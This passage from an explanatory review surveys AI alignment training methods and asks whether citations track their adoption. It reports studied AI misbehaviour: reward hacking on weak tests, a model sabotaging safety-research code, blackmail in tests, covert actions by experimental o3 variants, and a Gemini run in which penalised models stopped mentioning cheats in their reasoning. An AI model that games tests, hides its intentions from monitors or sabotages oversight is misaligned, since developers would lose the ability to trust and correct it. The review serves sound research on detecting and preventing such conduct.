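where P is the reward model's own estimate of that chance. The loss is lowest when P is also 0.8, which requires B's score to be 1.39 above A's. A single human vote for B would keep pushing the two scores further apart. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

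People still played a large part. The reward model learned from about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. The researchers also chose the principles, in a way they call fairly ad hoc.

Crowdworkers then compared models with 52 billion parameters and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the Constitutional AI models were less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while earlier workers had rewarded the older models for being evasive.

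All of this is an experiment, and the paper doesn't name a product when describing it. The evidence of use comes from Anthropic's later statements. Anthropic named the method in its documentation for Claude 3. In January 2026, when it published a much longer constitution, it said its current approach had grown out of Constitutional AI, which it had used on Claude since 2023. These statements don't show that today's models still go through both of the 2022 stages.

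Two other developers have reported using a version of Constitutional AI. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models (2023) describes a recipe "loosely inspired" by it, in which a model revised answers and chose between them according to Google's content policies. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (2024) says the company used the constitutional approach on questions that no program could check, with V3's own votes as the feedback. Google kept both revision and comparison under written rules, so it clearly adopted a modified form of the method. The evidence for DeepSeek is a little weaker because its report says almost nothing about the principles.

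These two reports are much better evidence of adoption than the paper's 212 influential citations, which classifier mistakes alone could account for.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with Constitutional AI may never be given the principles that shaped its training data. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that instead teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

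Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away. A reasoning model receives this request together with OpenAI's written rules on helping with crime. The model writes out its reasoning, refers to the relevant rule and refuses. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the result, and OpenAI discards the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the model has to learn to recall the rules.

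Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge checks the model's answers against the rules. The judge does not see the model's reasoning at this stage, because Guan and colleagues were concerned that rewarding it directly could teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

In the main comparison, OpenAI's o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. This doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training method, because o1 also had far more training in reasoning. In a more informative ablation, a smaller model did best with safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning, worst with it in neither, and in between with it in only one.

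The paper also states, "We used this approach to align OpenAI's o-series models." OpenAI said it used the same approach to align gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

An experiment with deliberative alignment does not always show adoption, even when it involves a famous model. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported using the method to train experimental versions of o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly against their instructions. The rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but this result does not describe the o3 that people were using.

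No other developer is known to have reported training a released model with deliberative alignment. But a company could train a model to reason over the company's policies and call the procedure something else, so other developers should be listed as "no reported use". Other researchers do work on the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), for example, looks for ways to make reasoning models safer when they answer, and it cites Guan and colleagues.

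### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deals with training data that contains bad behaviour. Suppose a task in the dataset is to write a program that finds a number's smallest divisor above 1, and the only test uses the number 10. A program that always returns 2 will pass. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. SFT on many such programs teaches a model to cheat.

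In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) left the bad programs in the training data but added an instruction to the requests, saying that the code should work only on the given test and fail on everything else. After training, they gave the model requests without this instruction.

Asking for cheating during training can reduce it afterwards, and the loss helps to explain why. Suppose that a model would write the cheating program 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 50% of the time after a request to cheat. The SFT loss is −log of the probability, or 4.6 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The request to cheat therefore leaves training much less to change, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat habitually. Wichers and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and they found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before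 training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their tests.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen 2 model with 7 billion parameters on a dataset in which every program cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it had learned from the cheating programs how to follow a request and write valid code.

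The method also worked on small models from the Llama and Gemma families, but it is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy in maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Developers must also know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent. The training sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

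#### Two papers with one title

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues studied the same method at the same time in *Inoculation Prompting*. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they left out that instruction after training, the model replied in English but still in capitals.

The two groups released their papers on the same day. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, the groups discovered the overlap too late to merge their work, so they agreed to share a name Tan's group had proposed. Someone who uses the method can therefore reasonably cite either paper. Software that matches references by title could also confuse the two papers, since their titles differ only after the colon.

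In one of Tan's experiments, where half of the data was bad, a general instruction to misbehave worked much less well than one that described exactly when to misbehave. Wichers, however, reported good results from a general instruction to cheat, using coding data that was also half bad. The two discussed this difference under the announcement and suggested further experiments.

#### From small models to Claude

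Neither paper reports that a company trained a released model this way, and Wichers and colleagues tested the method only with SFT. The evidence of use came about six weeks later, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat in coding tasks from Claude's own reinforcement learning. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for AI safety research. When the researchers stated in the prompts that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated nearly every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

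When Anthropic published this work, it said it had started using inoculation prompting in Claude's training. The paper by Wichers and colleagues has some co-authors who work at Anthropic, and the research was part of the company's fellowship programme, so this is own-lab adoption. Anthropic did not say which Claude models it meant. There is no known report of another developer using the technique.

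Anyone who checked in October 2025 could only have written "no reported use". Writing "not used" would have been a guess, possibly already wrong, because a company can use a method for months before mentioning it.

### Advice, documents and stories in Claude's training

Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training data. Transcripts with ethical reasoning cut misbehaviour to about 3%, but they do not represent how Anthropic trained its later models. The transcripts closely resembled the tests, since both gave the model a chance to do something like sabotage a rival. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models Anthropic has trained on such scenarios. The team worried that this training would fix the tested behaviour but not the underlying problem.

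They preferred a dataset in which a user has the dilemma and the model gives advice. A tenant might ask, for example, whether to forge a neighbour's complaint to speed up a repair. The model would explain why that is wrong and suggest something better. Claude wrote the data in these steps:

1. It drafted a difficult situation based on one section of its constitution.
2. It reviewed the draft and improved it.
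3. It wrote an answer, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the whole exchange with the relevant section in view and rewrote the answer.

Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, while the test-like transcripts took about 85 million tokens to reach the same level. The rate rose to 19% when the team left out the final rewriting, but only to 2% when they left out the step that improved the draft.

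The rewriting step looks very much like the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model revises an answer according to written principles. The 2022 method seems to be part of the newer one and to account for most of its effect. A tally that treated the two as unrelated would not show this.

Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about well-behaved AI, comes before SFT. In an experiment with a large set of both, the model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%. Converting the documents into questions and answers taught the model less about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn facts mainly from ordinary text, and learn from chats how to use them.

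The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on a small Claude model. But that training used only harmlessness tasks, so this result is weak evidence that the improvement would last through long training on coding or maths.

Anthropic says it has used these techniques since Opus 4.5, which is strong evidence that the lab has adopted its own methods. But it does not specify how much of each dataset went into which model, so the statement is rather weak evidence about any particular ingredient.

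There are no known reports of use outside Anthropic, although the general idea is older than Anthropic's post. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to build preferences into pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other laboratories will be able to apply their techniques, but warn that results may differ with another company's base models and training software.

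### OpenAI's search for new training methods

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, said the company was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter, which might suggest that it had taken up the same idea.

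This shows at most that OpenAI was experimenting, not adoption, because the company named neither a method nor a model trained with one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will share results in future updates. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) quotes the company's admission that current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

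Later use would not show that OpenAI had borrowed from Anthropic either. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), says that OpenAI's update to its Model Spec echoes Constitutional AI. But we can infer little about training from the fact that both companies have written principles, and OpenAI had already trained models to reason over its rules in 2024. The documents also differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that OpenAI's consists of rules for action while Claude's constitution emphasises character, and that the update, if anything, widened this difference.

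The entry for OpenAI should therefore be "exploring", with the date. It could change to "adopted" if a future system card says that OpenAI trained a released model to understand the reasons for its rules.

### Google's policy on written reasoning

Some safety practices consist of not doing something, such as not penalising a reasoning model when its thoughts mention a plan to cheat. These models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers can read them for signs of cheating. If a model is penalised for mentioning such plans, it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

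Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why with the example of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. It also reports that the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

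If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones among them would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the model's reasoning could have concluded that the problem was going away.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a likely cause of the change, though this comparison covers only two runs. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes Google saying that the run was small and not part of any production model. The experiment therefore supports the policy, while the evidence that Google follows it is the company's own statement.

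OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion earlier. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that a model penalised for bad thoughts could learn to hide its intentions, and advised developers against strong pressure of this kind. The judge used in deliberative alignment also did not see the model's reasoning. At least two developers have therefore reported some version of the practice. Google may have learned from OpenAI's work or reached the same view independently, so there is little basis for crediting its policy to one paper.

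For a method that consists of not penalising a model's reasoning, it is better to count only developers that say they chose not to. Counting those that never considered it would include the developers of nearly every early chatbot. This rule will miss some adopters, because companies seldom list what they left out of training. Public code doesn't help either, since there is no separate trainer to download for this method.

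Google's accident shows that a company can sincerely hold the policy and still break it through a programming mistake, so a statement of policy is slightly weaker evidence than a check of the training runs.

### AI safety via debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), from OpenAI, proposes a way to supervise models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which model was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner.

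Suppose one model says that the tenant may stop paying rent, and the other replies that the lease requires written notice first and points to the clause. The first must then show that the clause doesn't apply. The argument has narrowed to one clause, so the judge doesn't need to read the whole lease or know housing law. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, as proponents hope, honesty would be the winning strategy.

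The paper supports this with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can check a short proof can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle questions in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much more. Real debaters are not perfect, and a person may find a lie more persuasive than the truth when the truth is complicated.

The original experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels from each picture, and it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when those pixels were chosen at random. When two programs chose the pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

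*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) later tested debate between language models by asking people questions about stories they could not read. People answered 88% correctly after following a debate, compared with 60% without help. This is encouraging, but the study used debate to check answers, and nobody trained a released assistant on the verdicts.

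Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published work on debate, but none of these companies is known to have said that it trained a released model with it.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot has to work out what the person wants from their actions, and the person can act in ways that teach the robot.

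Suppose an assistant is equally unsure whether a tenant wants to move out or stay. Sending the landlord a notice to leave is worth 10 if the tenant wants to move and −20 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of sending the notice is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

Suppose the assistant can ask first, but asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. It will then send the notice only when the tenant wants to move. The expected value of asking is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so it asks. The assistant checks because it is uncertain about the goal, without needing a rule that requires it to.

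RLHF also infers what people want from their behaviour, but it usually does so before the assistant starts work, and the assistant then pursues a fixed reward. In the Berkeley game, the assistant learns about the goal as part of the task. In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot moved around a grid. It learned the reward better when the person gave demonstrations meant to teach it than when the person collected as much reward as possible.

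This is much harder to do with language models, because someone would have to specify the possible goals and recalculate the probability of each one after every message. No developer is known to have reported doing so for a released model.

Current guidelines do include an aim similar to the paper's. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI instructs the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, but not to treat its prediction as the user's decision. This is similar to the behaviour of the assistant that asks before sending the notice. Any of the training methods above could produce this behaviour, though, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI used the Berkeley method.

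People also carry ideas between institutions in ways that citations and training reports don't record. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley paper's four authors, is also an author of Google's post about Gemini 4. Her work on human goals may well have influenced how Google thinks about safety, but that wouldn't justify listing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a method used in Gemini.

### Own-lab and cross-lab adoption

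The table covers public statements up to early December 2026. "None known" means that there is no known report of use.

| Method | First described | Own-lab adoption | Adoption elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley, 2016 | Not applicable (a university) | None known |
| Debate | OpenAI, 2018 | None known | None known |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, 2022 | Claude | Google and DeepSeek, in modified form |
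| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, 2024 | o-series and gpt-oss | None known |
| Not penalising written reasoning | No single origin | OpenAI, in deliberative alignment | Google |
| Inoculation prompting | Two groups, one linked to Anthropic, 2025 | Claude, models not named | None known |
| Training on advice, documents and stories | Anthropic, 2026 | Every production Claude from Opus 4.5 | None known |

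Labelling a technique "not used" rather than "none known" requires a fairly complete account of how a model was trained. Ai2 publishes the data and code for its Olmo models, so if debate appears nowhere in Olmo 3's training, it is reasonable to say that Ai2 did not use it there. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less, so a technique's absence from what they publish is weak evidence that they did not use it.

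The right-hand column probably understates use. A company gets credit for naming a method it invented, but has less to gain from naming one it borrowed from a competitor. These methods are also easier to rename than an algorithm such as GRPO, which usually keeps its name when another company adopts it. Constitutional AI, for example, needs a set of principles, and another company will naturally use its own and may describe the result as training on its safety policy.

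Constitutional AI has the most citations and the most reported adopters of the recent methods here, so its citations match its use. It had also been public for four years by December 2026, while Anthropic's documents and stories had been public for only seven months. But time cannot be the whole explanation, since debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are older still. Constitutional AI could replace one kind of label in a process that companies were already running. Debate would have required them to train two opposing models and find judges for their arguments, and an assistant based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would have needed a workable list of everything its user might want.

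## Citations earned as benchmarks and baselines

Researchers who introduce a training method usually compare it with older ones, called baselines. The paper behind each baseline gains a citation, even if the new method beats it and nobody ever trains a released model with either. Papers that introduce tests, called benchmarks, also gain citations when someone reports a score on them.

Research on preference training produces many baseline citations. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists SLiC, KTO and other earlier methods as baselines for a new one, with the range of settings searched for each. One of these baselines combines DPO and SimPO. A month later, *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposed a modified SimPO with one setting to choose instead of two, and reported better results. The next group to modify SimPO may well have to include ξ-DPO as a baseline.

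### Twenty variants without an adopter

Suppose 20 research groups publish variants of one preference-training method, one after another, and no developer trains a released model with any of them. If each group compares its variant only with the original method, the original gains 20 citations. If each group also compares its variant with all the earlier ones, the second paper cites the first variant, the third paper cites the first two, and the twentieth cites 19. The variants then have

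1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190

citations between them. Together with the original's 20, that makes 210 citations without a single adoption of a variant. With 40 variants, the total would be 820, because the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of variants.

Few papers have room to compare a new variant with 19 others. If each group compares its variant with the original and only the three most recent variants, the variants receive 54 citations in total instead of 190.

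Suppose twenty variants of a technique are published one after another, and each paper cites all the earlier variants as baselines. The first variant will have 19 citations from these papers and the last will have none, regardless of their quality. If a developer adopted the twentieth, the only variant in use would rank last by citations. Counting only influential citations might not help much, because Semantic Scholar's classifier can misclassify a detailed comparison as use.

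If 20 papers compare their new methods against an earlier one, the earlier paper gains 20 citations whether or not developers use its method. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are all common baselines. Developers also use DPO, but the main published recipes don't include the other three.

### Do the variants improve on DPO?

If the variants were much better than DPO, it would be odd for developers to ignore them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one program, so that the preference methods differed only in their loss functions. Li then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and each of 19 variants, five times per method, and tested the resulting models on school maths problems.

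With 19 comparisons, one variant could easily look better by luck. Li therefore set a strict threshold for the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if two methods were equally good. The usual limit of 0.05, divided by 19, is about 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse. The table shows some of the results:

| Method | Average score | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
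|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

This doesn't show that the variants are no better than DPO. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. Li says the experiment could reliably detect a gain of one point, which is hard to believe because ORPO's four-point lead fell short of the threshold.

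A software bug also caused many of the runs to use the training data in the same order. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final loss was identical in all five runs, so the repeats were not as independent as they should have been. Li fixed the bug and retrained the model with SFT, DPO and three of the variants, three times each. IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, scored 52.2%, compared with 49.1% for DPO. This difference is several times the variation between either method's runs, so a few variants may bring modest gains on this kind of problem.

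The ranking also changed with the size of the model. With seven billion parameters, SimPO scored highest of the five methods tested, at 85.8%, two points above DPO. The choice of test mattered too. On harder, competition-style problems, the scores of five methods for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were within 0.54 points of each other. Depending on the model and the test, an honest researcher could therefore report that SimPO improved on DPO, failed or did about as well.

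Li used each variant's published default settings, which may have been wrong for this model. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on settings such as the learning rate and β, and that developers need to tune them for each model, dataset and test. This sensitivity can also make a new method look better than it is. If its inventors tune it carefully but run DPO with the defaults, they may credit the new loss with gains that came from tuning.

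In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including DPO, ORPO and SimPO, mainly on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. They tuned every method, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The advantages that earlier papers had claimed often disappeared, and after tuning every method performed about as well as DPO or worse.

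Results depended most on whether the loss compares the two answers with each other, as DPO's does, or separately raises the probability of the good one and lowers that of the bad one. To make the comparison fair, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and a β setting, which it originally lacked. These changes improved ORPO, so they can't explain why it failed to beat DPO.

Li did not tune the methods, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested fewer of them, but together the two studies make it unlikely that developers missed a large improvement by staying with DPO, at least for models of this size. Li compares the result with what happened with generative adversarial networks, an older way of producing images. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues found that most variants of these networks did not beat the original under equal conditions, despite the many papers claiming improvements.

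### What failed comparisons are worth

Baseline citations can record useful work even when nobody adopts the cited method. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO with DPO on two tasks that involve writing Amazon reviews. None of the four consistently beat DPO, and several were noticeably worse in some cases, so the researchers used DPO for the rest of their experiments. Their citations to the four variants record methods they tried and rejected, which could save other researchers time.

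At least one of those citations seems to have gone to the wrong paper. The reference for CPO is a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues, which can't describe a variant of DPO because it came out six years before DPO. The researchers probably meant contrastive preference optimization, a 2024 method with the same initials.

Testing six values of β and four learning rates takes 24 training runs per method, so a developer who wanted to tune all 19 of Li's variants this thoroughly would need 456 runs for a single model and dataset. Published comparisons let the developer skip most of these runs. If the variants really are no better than DPO, it makes sense that they are widely cited but absent from the recipes, because researchers checked the ideas and developers had no reason to use them.

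Long use as a baseline is also a point in a method's favor, because researchers choose baselines that readers will take seriously. They were still comparing new methods with DPO in 2026, three years after it appeared.

A citation count doesn't show which method won. A paper adds one to KTO's count whether it finds KTO best or worst. Researchers have little reason to publish a new method that loses to its baselines, so most comparisons in papers on new methods will show the older ones losing. Controlled comparisons by researchers who aren't promoting their own variant are much better evidence about which ideas to drop, but each comparison still adds only one citation per method.

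### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A paper that reports a benchmark score has used the benchmark, but the model's developer may not have used any particular safety method. The score would be a better sign of safety work if it rose mainly because of such work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety scores instead rise with a model's general ability.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They combined these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

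| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to produce harmful answers | −0.31 |
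| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". The company's report would add a citation to TruthfulQA even if nobody had done any new work on honesty.

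The choice of metric could also reverse the result for a single property. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which captures just the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

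#### Replies and later tests

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models included Llama 2 and early versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral. At the time, a reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the study, pointed out that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation might partly reflect that training. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and may not last, but defended them as a practical way to start looking for safety problems that making models larger won't solve by itself.

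Another reader argued that correlation is the wrong measure if all models score nearly the same. If ten models score between 70% and 71% on a safety test, in exact order of ability, the correlation is 1. But a more capable model would score barely higher, so a company could hardly advertise the difference. The author largely accepted this point too.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four newer benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge, but the rate at which models recognised safe records had a correlation of 0.16 with that test. Among the first nine models tested, the second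 correlation was 0.85, so a smaller study could have reached the opposite conclusion.

R-Judge's headline score, called F1, has a more basic problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe therefore catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

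F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters got the best score of 18 models, which may partly reflect a lack of skill at using tools. The same model was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, getting only 4% of them right. A company could cite AgentHarm to appear responsible, and a critic of the same model could cite R-Judge.

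Other reviews suggest that Ren and colleagues' finding applies to some kinds of test more than others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% cover only known risks specified in advance. They also point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. The safetywashing result holds up better as a warning to check what a particular score measures than as a claim about safety benchmarks in general.

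### Which benchmarks attract citations

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for features that go with a high citation rate. They collected 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024 on jailbreaks, invented facts, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. For comparison, they also collected 382 other papers on the same topics. They measured each paper's citations per day since its release, excluding self-citations. Two researchers also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code.

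A benchmark's citation rate was most strongly linked to its authors' standing. The rank correlation between that rate and the highest h-index among the authors was 0.71. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of fame from that of better work.

Citation rates correlated less strongly (0.47) with the rate at which the papers' code gained stars on GitHub. Benchmarks had significantly more stars than the other papers but not significantly more citations. People who visit GitHub are often looking for something to run, which would favour benchmarks over papers that mainly offer an idea or an attack.

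Benchmarks whose code ran had a higher citation rate than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), and so did those whose code ran without any repairs. There was no clear difference between benchmarks whose code needed repairs and those with no accessible code. The study's comparison of citation rates for working and broken code was inconclusive. Automated measures of code quality, such as how easy the code is to maintain, had no significant link with citations.

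Chu and colleagues describe these as findings about adoption, but they had no direct record of who ran each benchmark. They say no such record exists, and use citations and stars instead. Those are reasonable substitutes for studying popularity, but the study can't settle whether citations match actual use, because the correlation of 0.47 is between citations and stars, and neither is a direct record of use.

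Two papers can cite the same benchmark and report scores from slightly different tests, and even a list of everyone who ran the benchmark would not show the difference. Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks ran as supplied, and about nine more ran after repairs. Some had stopped working because OpenAI changed the software that researchers use to send requests to its models. One of the two testers rewrote the affected code, while the other added a compatibility layer for the old code.

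#### Reproducible results

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, found a similar advantage for reproducible work. Machine learning papers had higher citation rates if an independent attempt to reproduce their results had succeeded, as did papers with public code. Raff had picked many of the papers out of personal interest, so they may not represent the whole field.

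An earlier study of psychology, economics and social science concluded that papers which failed to replicate received more citations. Raff reanalysed its data and found no relationship in any of the three fields. The earlier study used a statistical model that assumes the variance of the citation counts equals their average, but the average was 438 and the variance was 504,639. The model could therefore easily treat random variation as a real difference.

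Raff also found that machine learning papers with more tables had higher citation rates, and suggests that tables make it easy for later authors to reuse the results. They can copy a method's benchmark score from a table instead of running the method again. Raff did not test this explanation, but it fits the way authors choose baselines. Public code and a clear table of results make a method convenient to compare with, whether or not it would work well in a company's full training recipe.

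## Testing the match by rank correlation and order of events

Among five training methods published in 2023 and 2024, the rank correlation between citations and reported use is 0.79, out of a possible 1. That result depends entirely on DPO, which has both the most citations and the most users. The order of events is a little more informative. DPO already stood out from other papers of its age when the first well-known model trained with it appeared, whereas GRPO seems to have become popular only after DeepSeek used it to train R1.

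### Ten methods and their users

The table shows how many developers are known to have reported training a released model with each method. "RLHF with PPO" means InstructGPT's version, so its count includes only OpenAI and Meta.

| Method | Published | Developers | Developers other than its own lab | Citations in Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2023 | 7 | 7 | 2,025 in November 2024; 7,806 in spring 2026 |
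| GRPO | 2024 | 3 | 2 | Outside the top 40 in November 2024 |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2,673 in spring 2026 |
| RLHF with PPO | 2022 | 2 | 1 | No matching count |
| Deliberative alignment | 2024 | 1 | 0 | No matching count |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | 1 | 0 | No matching count |
| KTO | 2024 | 0 | 0 | Outside the top 40 in November 2024 |
| ORPO | 2024 | 0 | 0 | Outside the top 40 in November 2024 |
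| SimPO | 2024 | 0 | 0 | Outside the top 40 in November 2024 |
| Debate | 2018 | 0 | 0 | Hundreds, no exact count |

The comparison excludes RLHF with PPO, deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting because they have no citation count from either date. The other seven techniques have to be compared in two groups, one for each date, with DPO in both.

The November 2024 figures come from Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024), who looked up 127,127 AI preprints posted between January 2023 and September 2024. To adjust for age, they scored each paper by roughly how many standard deviations its citations were above the average for papers posted the same week. DPO scored 33.6 and came seventh. The paper on Meta's first LLaMA model had 9,170 citations but came eighth, because it appeared three months earlier and was compared with papers that had more citations.

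The papers that introduced KTO, ORPO, SimPO and GRPO (the last in *DeepSeekMath*) all appeared in the same period but missed the top 40, where the 40th paper scored 16.6. They probably had too few citations for their age. But Leiter and colleagues also removed papers that had been public before their preprints, so any of the four could be missing for that reason instead.

### Calculating the rank correlation

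Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its place in the order, then calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of places. Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy. DPO ranks first by citations, and the other four are impossible to tell apart, so they share places two to five and each gets 3.5. DPO also ranks first by number of developers, followed by GRPO, while KTO, ORPO and SimPO share places three to five and each gets 4.

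The average place is 3 in both orders. The next step is to subtract 3 from every rank and multiply each method's two differences together:

| Method | Citation rank | Use rank | Differences from 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −2 and −2 | 4 |
| GRPO | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 and −1 | −0.5 |
| KTO | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| ORPO | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
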